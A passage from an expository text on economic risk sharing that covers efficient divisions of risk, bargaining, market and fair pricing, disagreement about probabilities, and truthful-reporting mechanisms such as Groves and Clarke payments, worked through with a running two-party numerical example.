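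Some common measures, such as value at risk, allow no efficient division. Value at risk is the loss that a party exceeds with a probability of, say, 5 per cent, regardless of how large the losses beyond that point are. It is cash invariant but not concave. The other members of a group could shift any amount of loss onto that party in its worst 5 per cent of states without changing its valuation, so the sum of valuations has no maximum for an efficient division to reach.

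### Adding up utilities without cash invariance

Without cash invariance, maximising the sum of certainty equivalents can leave one party with nothing. The venture shared by the log party and its more cautious partner in the previous section is worth 30 if the log party receives all of it but only 14.1 if the partner does. Both divisions are efficient, but maximising the sum would give everything to the log party, because moving safe money between the two changes how much each minds the risk.

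*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* (Aase, 2008) shows that when all parties have the same constant relative risk aversion a, each party's share of the total is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/a. If one of two partners has four times the weight of the other, it should receive four fifths of every payoff when a is 1 and two thirds when a is 2.

Adding the expected utilities doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because the division with the largest sum depends on the arbitrary units of each utility. If A's utility is −exp(−x/30) and B's is −exp(−x/10), the largest sum requires A to pay B 8.24 on top of the 75/25 split. The utilities −30 exp(−x/30) and −10 exp(−x/10) describe the same preferences, but with them the largest sum requires no payment.

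John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gives the best-known argument for adding utilities. Harsanyi assumed that a society ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, as its members do, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

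This result leaves the weights open. Choosing them requires comparing one person's gain with another's, and Harsanyi proposed to do this by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being in any member's place. That is an ethical judgement, and two reinsurers negotiating a treaty may see no reason to accept it. The sum theorem for cash-invariant valuations needs no such judgement, because it only identifies which divisions waste money.

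### When the menu has no transfers

Many pools exclude side payments from the sharing rule itself. Ogaku studies a *menu*, a set of permitted divisions, in which each party bears some part of the loss and nobody profits from it. One technical reason for this restriction is that it prevents anyone from owing more than the total loss, whereas with unrestricted side bets there would be no limit on what a party might owe.

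The sum theorem fails on such a menu. Suppose A and B owe a loss of 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the menu lets them choose only what percentage each bears. Every split is Pareto efficient, because one party can bear less only if the other bears more. Moving from equal shares to 75% for A and 25% for B would cost A about 22.2 and save B about 24.3. B's saving would more than cover A's cost, but the menu doesn't allow a payment that B owes even when there is no loss.

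Ogaku solves this by keeping the transfers separate from the menu. A division on the menu is *transfer-Pareto efficient* if, once the parties can add sure payments that sum to zero, no other division on the menu with its own payments makes one of them better off and none worse off. The proof of the sum theorem works again because the parties can make the payments cᵢ, so the transfer-Pareto efficient divisions are exactly those that maximise the sum over the menu. For A and B, that division is 75/25.

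### Dividing the gain

The sum theorem does not determine how much A should pay for the extra quarter. Jouini and colleagues call the gain from the exchange, here 2.10, the *rent of risk exchange*. The table compares several ways to set the payment, starting from an equal split.

| How the parties set the payment | A pays B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes a final offer | 0.72 | 2.10 | 0 |
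| Nash's bargaining solution | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Competitive market prices | 1.90 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| B makes a final offer | 2.82 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Each keeps its original average payoff | 12.50 | −9.68 | 11.78 |

Jouini and colleagues point out that when one party makes a final offer and takes the whole rent, the other has no positive reason to agree. In experiments on the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The results suggest that the proposer should give up 30 or 40 per cent of the gain, although Jouini and colleagues expected more rational behaviour in the financial problems they studied. Posted-price mechanisms divide the rent differently, and the division depends on the order of moves and on how the prices are normalised.

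### Market prices

Suppose A and B can buy and sell *contingent claims*, contracts that each pay one unit of money in one state and nothing otherwise. In a *competitive equilibrium*, each party takes the prices as given and chooses the best payoffs it can afford, and demand equals supply at those prices.

At the 75/25 split, both parties value a unit after success at 0.082 units after failure, so the prices must have the same ratio. If a sure unit costs 1, a claim on a unit after failure costs 0.924 and a claim on a unit after success costs 0.076. The whole venture has a market price of 7.59, and A buys a quarter of it from B for 1.90.

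The price looks low for a venture worth 24.57 to the pair because it reflects the value of a small additional piece to owners who already carry much of this risk. The earlier pieces are worth more to them. Aase's formula for exponential utility gives the same price. It values any risk at its average after weighting each state by exp(−X/T), where X is the group's total payoff and T is its total risk tolerance.

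Borch seems to have changed his view of such markets after his 1962 paper, in which he doubted that they reach an efficient division. He later described the allocation in a competitive equilibrium as Pareto optimal in *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*. This is probably because the earlier paper treated uncertainty as a commodity with its own price, whereas the later model has a separate price for every state. Each party then trades until its marginal utilities are proportional to the prices, which is Borch's condition.

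Aase (1993), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, saw market equilibrium as the natural way to select one efficient division, because it also determines premiums. Aase proves that an equilibrium exists if marginal utility is infinite at zero and approaches zero for very large amounts, and if the total payoff stays between two positive limits. The equilibrium is also unique if nobody's relative risk aversion exceeds 1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Exponential utility violates both the marginal utility condition and the risk aversion condition, but still leads to a single equilibrium.

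But an equilibrium may not exist. In an example from Aase's later paper, the total is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and all the parties have the same constant relative risk aversion. If that risk aversion is above one half, the price of money rises so steeply as the total approaches zero that the model has no equilibrium. Aase cites estimates of relative risk aversion between 1 and 20, all above one half.

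At competitive prices, no party ends up worse off than before, since each can always afford to keep what it has. Filipović and Kupper also show that with cash-invariant valuations the outcome lies in the *core*, meaning that no subgroup could do better by leaving and sharing risks only among its members.

The main objection is that two parties have little reason to take prices as given, because A knows that buying less would push the price down. Borch, in the first paper on reciprocal treaties, compared the reinsurance market to a bargain counter rather than a supermarket with fixed prices. The outcome also depends on who owned what beforehand. If B had started with the whole venture, A would pay 5.69 for three quarters of it.

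### Fair prices

The parties could agree on a price they consider fair instead of letting supply and demand set it. In *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, Buhlmann and Jewell (1979) proposed that no company in a risk pool should profit at the others' expense in the long run. They called a pool fair if the risk each company brings in has the same premium as the risk it takes out, with all premiums calculated by the same formula. In the simplest case, the premium is the average loss.

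The condition selects one efficient division because it provides as many independent equations as there are unknowns. With n companies, only the ratios between their weights affect the division, so there are n − 1 weights to determine. There are n fairness equations, but only n − 1 are independent, because if n − 1 companies break even, the last one must as well.

Buhlmann and Jewell also ruled out negative payments, so that no company could profit from another's loss. The companies then share the total loss in layers. The company with the lowest risk tolerance relative to its premium bears all of the first layer, and others join in the higher layers. If the companies have exponential utility, those in a layer share it in proportion to their risk tolerances.

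In one calculation, two companies each have a risk tolerance of 10 and an average loss of 20. Pooling lowers the certain loss that each considers as bad as its risk from 34.1 to 24.6. As one company becomes more cautious, the other has to take on more of the largest losses without compensation. Once the cautious company's tolerance falls to about 4, the other would rather not pool.

The main objection to actuarial fairness is that it pays nobody for bearing risk. In the 75/25 split, A's share pays 37.50 on average, compared with 25 before, so if side payments are allowed, A would have to pay B 12.50. A would then be 9.68 worse off than with the equal split and would refuse.

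A fair pool can also lie outside the core. In another example, three companies with tolerances of 3, 10 and 20 each face an average loss of 10. The table shows the sure cost each company considers equivalent to its position.

| Risk tolerance | Alone | Pool of the two more tolerant companies | Pool of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.53 | 20.53 | 10.38 |
| 10 | 13.71 | 10.84 | 11.08 |
| 20 | 11.77 | 11.48 | 11.72 |

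All three companies prefer the pool of three to being alone, but the two more tolerant ones would do better without the cautious one. Joining saves the cautious company more than 10, so it could easily persuade the others by paying each 0.24. Buhlmann and Jewell acknowledged that such payments would abandon their original idea of fairness.

Pazdera, Schumacher and Werker (2013), in *Intra-group Risk Sharing under Financial Fairness*, use prices from an outside market instead. A division is *financially fair* if what each party receives has the same market value as what it brought in. They prove that for expected-utility maximisers who agree on the probabilities, exactly one division is both efficient and financially fair, and give an algorithm that finds it.

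For A and B, this again means that A buys a quarter of the venture, now at the outside price. Both gain only if the price of the whole venture is between 2.89 and 11.29. If the market valued the venture at 40, A would pay 10 and be left with 8.43, much less than the 15.60 from the equal split. A and B should sell the whole venture at that price, but Pazdera and colleagues study groups with limited access to the market.

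Their rule allows trades that the parties would not choose for themselves, so it suits groups whose members cannot easily leave. Pazdera and colleagues mention the divisions of a large company, whose accounting rules may forbid hidden subsidies, and the generations in a compulsory pension fund. The rule is much less suitable for independent insurers, who can decline to join.

Recent work uses "fair" to describe how a group reaches its decision. Escobar and Chong (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents*, consider one insurer and many policyholders, where a formula sets each premium from the risk that the policyholder passes on. Nobody can adjust a payment without changing the risk, so the sum theorem does not apply, and some Pareto efficient decisions maximise a weighted sum only if certain parties have zero weight.

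Escobar and Chong want every party to count exactly once. They make the decision in steps. The first step finds the decisions that are best for one party, or for a weighted combination of several. Each later step chooses among the remaining decisions on behalf of another party or group, until everyone has had one turn. They call a decision *inclusive and fair* if some such sequence can produce it. All of these decisions are Pareto efficient, and they include every decision that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive.

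With one policyholder and one insurer, the sequences produce every Pareto efficient decision. With more parties they can miss some, because one member's gain and another's equal loss can cancel out in a group's combined result. The weakness of this definition is that a party's turn may give it very little influence. If the first step leaves only one best decision, later parties have nothing to choose, and the definition doesn't limit how badly they may do.

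### Bargaining

In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can either agree on something or fall back on a known outcome. They should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in expected utility,

(E[u_A] − d_A)(E[u_B] − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the utilities they get without an agreement. Doubling one party's utilities doubles the product everywhere and does not change the choice, so the solution avoids the problem of units that spoils a simple sum.

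Nash derived the formula from four requirements. The agreement should be efficient, it should not depend on the utility scales, and it should treat parties in identical positions alike. If the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. In 1960 Borch suggested using the formula for reinsurance treaties, but Buhlmann and Jewell found it not fully satisfactory.

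For A and B, the solution is a 75/25 split with a payment of 1.75. A gains 1.07 and B 1.03. The gains are nearly equal because they are small compared with the parties' risk tolerances, so both utilities are almost straight lines over that range. When more is at stake, the more cautious party gains noticeably less. If A and B bargain over a sure 40 and get nothing without an agreement, A receives 24.4 and B 15.6.

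Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that when parties bargain over sure outcomes, Nash's solution gives a party more if its opponent becomes more risk averse. Roth and Rothblum found in 1982 that the effect can reverse when the agreement itself is risky. The running example shows both effects if B's risk tolerance falls from 10 to 5.

| What A and B bargain over | Without an agreement | A's gain if B's tolerance is 10 | A's gain if B's tolerance is 5 |
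|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide a sure 40 | Neither gets anything | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| How to divide the venture they own | Each keeps half | 1.07 | 1.72 |
| Buying the venture together for 22 | They do not buy it | 1.31 | 0.15 |

In the second case, B already carries a risk and becomes more eager to get rid of some of it, so there is more to gain from a deal and A receives part of the increase. In the third case, B starts out safe and has to be persuaded to take a risk. The venture is now worth only 22.31 to the pair, so hardly any gain is left to share.

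A more cautious partner can therefore be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on whether the risk comes from reaching an agreement or from failing to reach one. In the second case, B is like an insurer that wants to shed an existing catastrophe risk, and in the third, like one that a pool invites to take on new business.

Critics of Nash's solution have mostly attacked the fourth requirement. If A's best agreement is removed from the set, A's claim seems weaker, yet the solution may not change. Using the solution also requires knowing both parties' utilities, and a party has a reason to misreport its own if it could gain by appearing more or less cautious than it is.

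## Efficiency when the parties disagree about the probabilities

So far A and B have agreed on the chance of success. If they disagree, the probabilities no longer cancel out of Borch's condition, which becomes

k₁p₁(s)u₁′(y₁(s)) = k₂p₂(s)u₂′(y₂(s)) in every state s,

where p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the probabilities that the two parties give to state s. If p₁(s) is high relative to p₂(s), u₁′ must be relatively low, so the first party must receive more. Efficient divisions therefore contain *side bets*, in which each party takes more in the states that it thinks likelier than the other party does.

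### Giving up a sure payoff

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe two people who disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. One puts the chance at two thirds and the other at one third. Suppose A and B hold these beliefs, still with risk tolerances of 30 and 10, and each owns a sure sum of money. (The figures are again illustrative.)

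To A, a unit of money if the price is high is worth two units if it is low. To B it is worth only half a unit. Both would therefore like to trade one for one. With exponential utilities, taking logarithms of the new condition gives

y_A(s) = 0.75X(s) + 7.5 log(p_A(s)/p_B(s)) + a constant,

where 7.5 is the product of the two tolerances divided by their sum. The middle term is the side bet. Since log 2 is 0.693, B pays A 5.20 if the price is high and A pays B 5.20 if it is low. The table shows what the bet is worth to each party, first with their own beliefs and then with a single probability for both.

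| Chance of a high price | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's own | 1.32 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| 2/3 for both | 1.32 | −2.77 | −1.45 |
| 1/2 for both | −0.45 | −1.29 | −1.74 |
| 1/3 for both | −2.12 | 0.44 | −1.68 |

Both parties dislike risk, yet each gives up a sure payoff for a bet and expects to gain, because they disagree about the probabilities. If the same probability is used for both parties, whatever it is, the bet only moves money between them and adds risk, so their combined gain, adjusted for risk, is negative.

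The same formula applies to the venture. If A puts the chance of success at two thirds and B puts it at one third, A should take 85.4 per cent of the venture instead of 75 per cent. If A puts the chance at 90 per cent and B at 10 per cent, and the constant is zero, B receives 8.5 after success and 16.5 after failure, so B is better off if the venture fails. When the parties disagree about the probabilities, efficient divisions need not be comonotone, and a party can receive different amounts in two states with the same total.

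A party that profits from failure may be tempted to cause it or to misreport it. *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Ghossoub, Zhu and Chong, 2024) therefore allows only comonotone divisions. Under that restriction, A would take the whole venture and pay B a sure amount. The paper proves that, among the divisions that leave nobody worse off than before, the efficient ones are still those with the best sum of valuations. Each party can use its own probabilities, as long as its valuation is cash invariant.

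Side bets can also grow without bound. If A thought a high price impossible and B did not, the logarithm in the formula would be infinite. A would accept any loss in that state, so no division would be efficient without a limit on what A can owe.

### One probability for the group

When its members agree on the probabilities, a HARA group with a common slope ranks all risks the same way however it divides them. Wilson asked in 1968 when a group whose members disagree also acts as if it had one utility and one probability. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that it does so if and only if all the members have exponential utility. Any other group with mixed beliefs will accept some gambles between risks even though it would reject each of those risks on its own.

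An exponential group has the members' combined tolerance, and its probabilities are proportional to a product of theirs, each raised to the power of that member's share of the tolerance. For A and B this is

p_A(s)^(3/4) × p_B(s)^(1/4),

which puts the chance of a high oil price at 0.586. A's opinion counts for more because A can tolerate larger bets. The side bets do not depend on which venture the group chooses, so the members can settle them separately. But they should do so before any results come in.

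Logarithmic utility no longer gives the simple result it gave under shared beliefs. Borch's condition gives the group a weighted average of the members' probabilities, using the same weights that determine who gets more. The group's probability of a high oil price would be 0.583 if A had three quarters of the weight and 0.5 if the weights were equal. Whether the group should buy a venture tied to the oil price could therefore depend on how its members divide their money.

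Even in the exponential group, the group's probability depends on the members' risk tolerances as well as their opinions. If A and B swapped risk tolerances but kept their opinions, it would fall from 0.586 to 0.414. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a procedure that combines the opinions first, for instance by averaging them, and the utilities afterwards cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless it lets one member dictate.

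The oil bet shows why. Averaging the two opinions gives a probability of one half, at which the bet has a combined value of −1.74, so the group would reject a bet that both members want. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities avoids this problem because it concerns risk, where everyone uses the same given probabilities (Mongin and Pivato 2018).

The exponential group's single probability ranks only ventures, on the assumption that the members will add their side bets afterwards, so the group is only an apparent exception to the impossibility result. If the group used 0.586 to judge the oil bet itself, it would reject the bet too.

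### Spurious unanimity

The impossibility result forces a choice between respecting unanimous preferences and having a group that is as consistent as its members. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which dates from 1997, argues directly against respecting all unanimous preferences. The argument is about an outside observer, such as a regulator, who has to judge whether a change that everyone prefers is really better. It has three premises:

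1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer's reasons must come only from the people's preferences and their own reasons for them.

Under the second and third premises, the observer has to rely on the parties' reasons. A accepts the oil bet because A thinks the price will probably be high, while B accepts it because B thinks the price will probably be low. The observer cannot accept both reasons, and the third premise rules out any further principle for choosing between them. The agreement therefore gives the observer no reason to favor the bet, and Mongin calls it spurious. This does not make the bet bad, since the observer has no reason to prefer the opposite either.

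Mongin's main example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich neighbour. Some inhabitants want it because they expect foreign goods and people to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this unanimous support as a reason to fund the bridge.

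The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin supports it by noting that preferences may express mere tastes or overlook consequences. This reasoning seems right for a bridge that will change a whole country, but less so for two people who bet their own money and understand the terms. Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that people's joint decisions are binding, so the argument does not justify an observer in stopping A and B.

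Gilboa and colleagues put the objection more simply. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, they can trade fruit without either being mistaken, because tastes cannot be wrong. But if they trade because one thinks the chance of a high oil price is two thirds and the other thinks it is one third, at least one of them is mistaken.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) lists three sources of disagreement: private information, different initial beliefs, and mistakes in processing evidence. Private information alone cannot explain the bet. If A and B had started from the same beliefs, each would learn from the other's willingness to bet, and by a well-known theorem, rational parties in this position will not trade. The paper concentrates on mistakes, such as overconfidence, which give an observer a better reason to intervene than honest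 differences in initial beliefs do.

### Narrower versions of Pareto efficiency

An obvious way to avoid the impossibility result is to respect unanimous preferences only when the parties also agree on the probabilities and utilities behind them. Mongin shows that this works, but then gives a counterexample to the restricted rule. An urn contains a few white balls among many black ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and privately tell an observer whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Anyone who drew white expects the other to have drawn black, and so answers no. If both answer no, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even and the observer should reject the opinion they share.

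The counterexample assumes that people have not shared their information, which business partners usually can do. It is more of a problem for a regulator who collects separate opinions and averages them.

Gilboa and colleagues propose a different test. One division *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single probability, which nobody has to hold, at which they would all still prefer it. Their example is a computer scientist who is 90 per cent sure that a start-up will succeed but cannot risk her own money. An investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent supplies $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. If the investor is risk neutral, the deal suits both at any common probability above one in six, so it passes the test.

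When risk-averse parties start from sure payoffs, no bet can make all of them better off at a common probability. For all of them to gain, each one's average payoff at that probability would have to exceed its sure payoff. The averages would then add up to more than the total available, which is impossible.

The test does not always separate risk sharing from betting, because a side bet that would fail on its own can pass as part of a larger deal. Suppose A puts the venture's chance of success at two thirds and B puts it at one third. They start from the equal split, and A takes 85.4 per cent and pays B 3. This deal passes because both gain by their own beliefs and both would gain if they agreed on a probability of one half. But if they had first moved to 75/25, the further move to 85.4 per cent would fail, because 75/25 is efficient at every common probability.

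*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) offers a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each party's belief. The move to 85.4 per cent fails this test whatever A pays, because B would need at least 3.68 at A's probability and A would pay at most 1.85 at B's probability. The move from the equal split to 75/25 passes if A pays 1.45.

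Brunnermeier and colleagues go further and set aside the parties' preferences under their own beliefs. Their example is a real dispute between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe put the chance at 90 per cent and Bob at 10 per cent. They agreed to bet $100, although they would have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet and the winner would then pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

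Their *belief-neutral* criterion tests a division at every weighted average of the parties' probabilities. A division is belief-neutral inefficient if it is Pareto inefficient at all of these averages, and belief-neutral efficient if it is Pareto efficient at all of them. The oil bet is belief-neutral inefficient. At A's probability, for example, the bet is worth 1.32 to A, and B would be 1.45 better off paying A that amount than betting. Keeping the sure payoff is belief-neutral efficient.

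| Change | No-betting test | Gayer and colleagues' test | Result under the belief-neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a sure payoff to the oil bet | Fails | Fails | Inefficient |
| From the equal split to 75/25, A pays 1.45 | Passes | Passes | Efficient |
| From the equal split to 85.4/14.6, A pays 3 | Passes | Fails | Inefficient |

The no-betting test is the most cautious. It only stops some changes from counting as improvements, and it cannot justify undoing a bet, because the parties would object. The belief-neutral criterion can justify undoing a bet, but it sometimes gives no verdict. For example, if Bob thought the pillow was poisonous and that finding out was worth $100, the bet would be wasteful by Joe's belief but useful by Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines which belief a planner should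 select when the individuals' beliefs conflict and may all be wrong.

The tests also differ in which probabilities they consider. Gilboa and colleagues allow any probabilities, reasoning that if one party must be wrong, both may be. They admit that any deal would then pass if one added a state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss, even if nobody believed that state could happen.

### The right to act on one's own beliefs

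Defenders of ordinary Pareto efficiency can reply that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs, just as they are entitled to act on their own tastes. Each of A and B knows that the other disagrees and still wants to bet. A regulator that forbids the bet must think it knows better than at least one of them, even though it cannot say which one.

Brunnermeier and colleagues answer that each party, by its own beliefs, is harming the other. They compare this to an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others, which even libertarians accept as a reason for limits. The comparison is strained because the supposed victim has agreed to the bet, and one of the three authors disagreed with this use of the word.

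Gilboa and colleagues do not accept the reply either, but they think the case for restricting bets is strongest when institutions manage other people's money. A pension fund should not be able to defend a poor strategy by saying it holds unusually optimistic beliefs. The same seems true of insurers, whose policyholders did not choose the company's estimate of hurricane risk. The reply is much more convincing for two owners who risk only their own money, and efficiency judged by their own beliefs remains a reasonable aim for them.

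### Parties with several candidate probabilities

A party may not be confident enough to name a single probability. In the *max-min* model of Gilboa and Schmeidler, it has a set of candidate probabilities, called a set of priors, and values each payoff using whichever one makes it worth least. Suppose A's candidates for the chance of a high oil price run from one half to two thirds, and B's from one third to one half. A values the earlier bet at −0.45 and B at −1.29, so neither wants it. More generally, parties with sure payoffs will not bet if their sets have a probability in common, since each values the bet no more highly than it would at that probability.

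Such caution removes some of the bets that critics of Pareto efficiency object to, but it also complicates attempts to repair the criterion. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for parties who are unsure of the probabilities.

The worst case is an extreme way to express doubt. In the *smooth ambiguity* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, a party gives each candidate probability j a weight μⱼ and dislikes variation in how good the payoff looks across the candidates. In the exponential version, it first calculates the ordinary certainty equivalent CEⱼ(Y) at each candidate and then combines them:

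V(Y) = −θ log Σⱼ μⱼ exp(−CEⱼ(Y)/θ).

A smaller θ means a stronger dislike of not knowing the probability. If A gives equal weight to probabilities of one half and two thirds, the oil bet is worth 0.42 when θ equals A's risk tolerance of 30, because the formula then reduces to expected utility with the average probability. The bet is worth 0.09 when θ is 1, and its value approaches the worst case, −0.45, as θ approaches zero.

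As with exponential utility, a sure amount c raises every CEⱼ, and therefore V, by exactly c, so this version is cash invariant. The max-min valuation is also cash invariant if the valuation under each candidate prior is. With cash invariance, the efficient divisions are still those with the largest sum of valuations, and Ogaku (2025) proves in *Risk Sharing Among Many* that parties with different sets of priors can still reach an efficient division by posting prices in turn.

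## Asking the parties to report their utilities

Every way of choosing a division so far requires the parties' utilities, or at least their risk tolerances, and often only the parties themselves know these. The simplest procedure is to ask. A and B could each report a risk tolerance and divide the venture in proportion to the two numbers. (The figures for A and B remain illustrative.)

Truthful reports of 30 and 10 would lead to the efficient 75/25 split. But if no payments go with the shares, B would do better to report 30 as well. The parties would then split the venture equally, which is worth 0.72 more to B but 2.10 less to the two parties combined.

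A has the same reason to exaggerate, because a bigger share of a venture that cannot lose money is always worth more. If the rules cap reports at 100, both parties should report 100 whatever the other does, so they split the venture equally. If they had to share a loss instead, both would understate their risk tolerance to avoid bearing it.

### The revelation principle

A *direct revelation mechanism* computes the division and the transfers from the utilities the parties report. According to the *revelation principle*, if the parties can reach a result in an equilibrium of some mechanism, they can also reach it by reporting truthfully in a direct one.

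*Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard proof. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which each party's strategy determines what it does for every utility it might have. A new mechanism then asks each party to report its utility and does on its behalf what its strategy prescribes for that utility in the old mechanism. Misreporting in the new mechanism has the same effect as departing from the equilibrium in the old one, so no party gains by it.

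The revelation principle does not make the result efficient. Applied to the capped rule, it gives a mechanism that asks A and B for their tolerances, enters 100 for both whatever they answer, and splits the venture equally. A and B lose nothing by telling the truth, but only because their answers have no effect. The new mechanism may also have other, worse equilibria, so the principle does not guarantee full implementation.

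The revelation principle is most useful for proving that a result is impossible. If no truthful direct mechanism achieves the result, no other mechanism does under the same kind of equilibrium.

The most demanding kind makes truthful reporting a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best for a party whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the same slides state, shows how restrictive this is. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, the parties may rank them in any way, and every outcome is possible under some reports. If truthful reporting is always a dominant strategy, one party must be a dictator, whose favourite outcome is always chosen. Transfers make it possible to avoid this result because the parties' preferences are no longer arbitrary. Everyone wants more money, and with cash-invariant utilities everyone values an extra unit of it equally whatever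 the division.

### Payments that make truth a dominant strategy

Theodore Groves found the right payments in the 1970s. Let Uᵢ(d) be party i's true certainty equivalent for a division d on the menu, and wᵢ(d) the value it reports. The mechanism chooses the division d* with the largest sum of reported values and pays party i

tᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ(d*) + hᵢ,

where the sum covers all parties except i, and hᵢ is any amount that does not depend on i's own report.

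Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives a short proof that truth is then a dominant strategy. Because utilities are cash invariant, party i's total is

Uᵢ(d*) + Σⱼ wⱼ(d*) + hᵢ.

Party i cannot change hᵢ. It can affect the other two terms only through the division the mechanism chooses, so it wants the division that makes their sum as large as possible. If it reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses that division. This holds whatever the others report, so party i doesn't need to know anything about them. Other mechanisms, such as those in which one party announces a utility and another may challenge it, rely on the parties knowing each other's utilities.

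In the *pivotal* form, which Edward Clarke proposed, hᵢ is minus the largest total that the others could get from the menu if the decision ignored party i's report. Party i then pays the amount by which its report lowers the others' total, which is zero if the report does not change the decision.

Suppose the menu consists of 50/50, 75/25 and 100/0, the three divisions in the first section's table. Truthful reports lead to 75/25. The payments below come from unrounded figures.

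| Who pays | Other party's best option on the menu | Other party's value at 75/25 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.86 (50/50) | 6.14 | 0.72 |
| B | 19.74 (100/0) | 18.43 | 1.32 |

After the payments, A has 17.71 and B has 4.83. If B exaggerated its dislike of 75/25 enough to get the equal split, B would pay 4.14, the difference between A's 19.74 and 15.60, and end up with 2.73 instead of 4.83. If A exaggerated enough to get the whole venture, A would pay 6.86 and end up with 12.88 instead of 17.71.

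However, the payments that make the parties report truthfully use up almost all of the gain. They add up to 2.04, which has to leave the pair, and moving from the equal split to 75/25 raised the pair's total by only 2.10. The money cannot simply be refunded, because a refund that depends on a party's own report changes what that party wants to report.

The loss also falls unevenly. A is 2.10 better off and B is 2.04 worse off than with an equal split and no payments. B pays 1.32 because the menu includes an option that gives A everything. Without that option, 75/25 would be A's favourite and B would pay nothing, but B would still be 0.72 worse off than with the equal split.

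Pram and Schipper (2025) write in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* that the Clarke mechanism is well known never to need outside money and to give everyone a reason to take part. This is true for A and B if refusing would leave them with nothing, but B would refuse if each already owned half the venture.

### Why the payments do not balance

The amounts hᵢ are free as long as they do not depend on i's own report, so one might hope to choose them so that the transfers sum to zero. For two parties, the transfers add up to

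W + h_A + h_B,

where W is the largest sum of reported values. For this to be zero, W has to split into one amount that depends only on A's report and another that depends only on B's.

The best total, W, does not split in this way for the venture. Suppose that the menu contains every percentage split and that each party's tolerance could be anything from 10 to 30. W is then 31.21 if both tolerances are 30, 13.73 if both are 10, and 24.57 if one is 30 and the other 10. If W did split, its values in the first two cases would add up to the same total as its values in the two mixed cases, since both pairs contain the same four reports. But the first pair adds up to 44.94 and the second to 49.14, so no choice of h_A and h_B balances the budget every time.

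Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if the parties might have any valuations at all, only Groves payments make truth a dominant strategy when the decision is efficient. Holmström extended their result to much smaller sets of valuations, as long as any valuation in the set can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Exponential utilities with tolerances from 10 to 30 meet this condition, so A and B have no alternative to Groves payments and cannot have an efficient division, truth as a dominant strategy and a balanced budget all at once.

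*The VCG Mechanism*, another set of lecture slides, explains why the payments are so constrained. A party's report may affect its payment only by changing the division, because if two reports led to the same division but different payments, the party would always choose the one with the lower payment.

Echenique and Núñez (2024) point out in *Price & Choose* that Groves payments also depend on cash invariance. Without it, a payment of 1 need not be worth 1 to the party that receives it, and the proof fails. Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 theorem suggests that the problem is then even harder. When people exchange ordinary goods, no direct mechanism that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy can always give an efficient result that leaves everyone at least as well off as before (Schwartz 2016, *Info in networked world*). Risk sharing is such an exchange, with money after success and money after failure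 as the goods. But Hurwicz allowed all well-behaved preferences, so his theorem does not by itself settle the narrower case of expected utility.

### Balancing the budget with weaker incentives

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by dropping the requirement that truthful reporting be a dominant strategy. In their *expected-externality* mechanism, a truthful report is a party's best report on average if the others are truthful and everyone knows how likely each possible utility is.

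The mechanism credits each party with the *average* value that the others would get from the decision, given that party's report. A's credit therefore depends on A's report and the probabilities of B's possible utilities, but not on what B actually reports. B can pay A's credit, and A can pay B's, without affecting the payer's incentives, and the transfers then sum to zero. On average, A's value plus A's credit equals the pair's total value, so A wants the decision that maximises the total, as under Groves payments.

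Suppose each party's tolerance is equally likely to be 10 or 30, independently of the other's, and the menu again contains every percentage split. If a party reports 30, a partner with a tolerance of 10 gets a quarter of the venture, worth 6.14 to it, and a partner with a tolerance of 30 gets half, worth 15.60. The party's credit is the average of these values, 10.87. If the party reports 10, a partner with a tolerance of 10 gets half and a partner with a tolerance of 30 gets three quarters, so the credit is 12.65.

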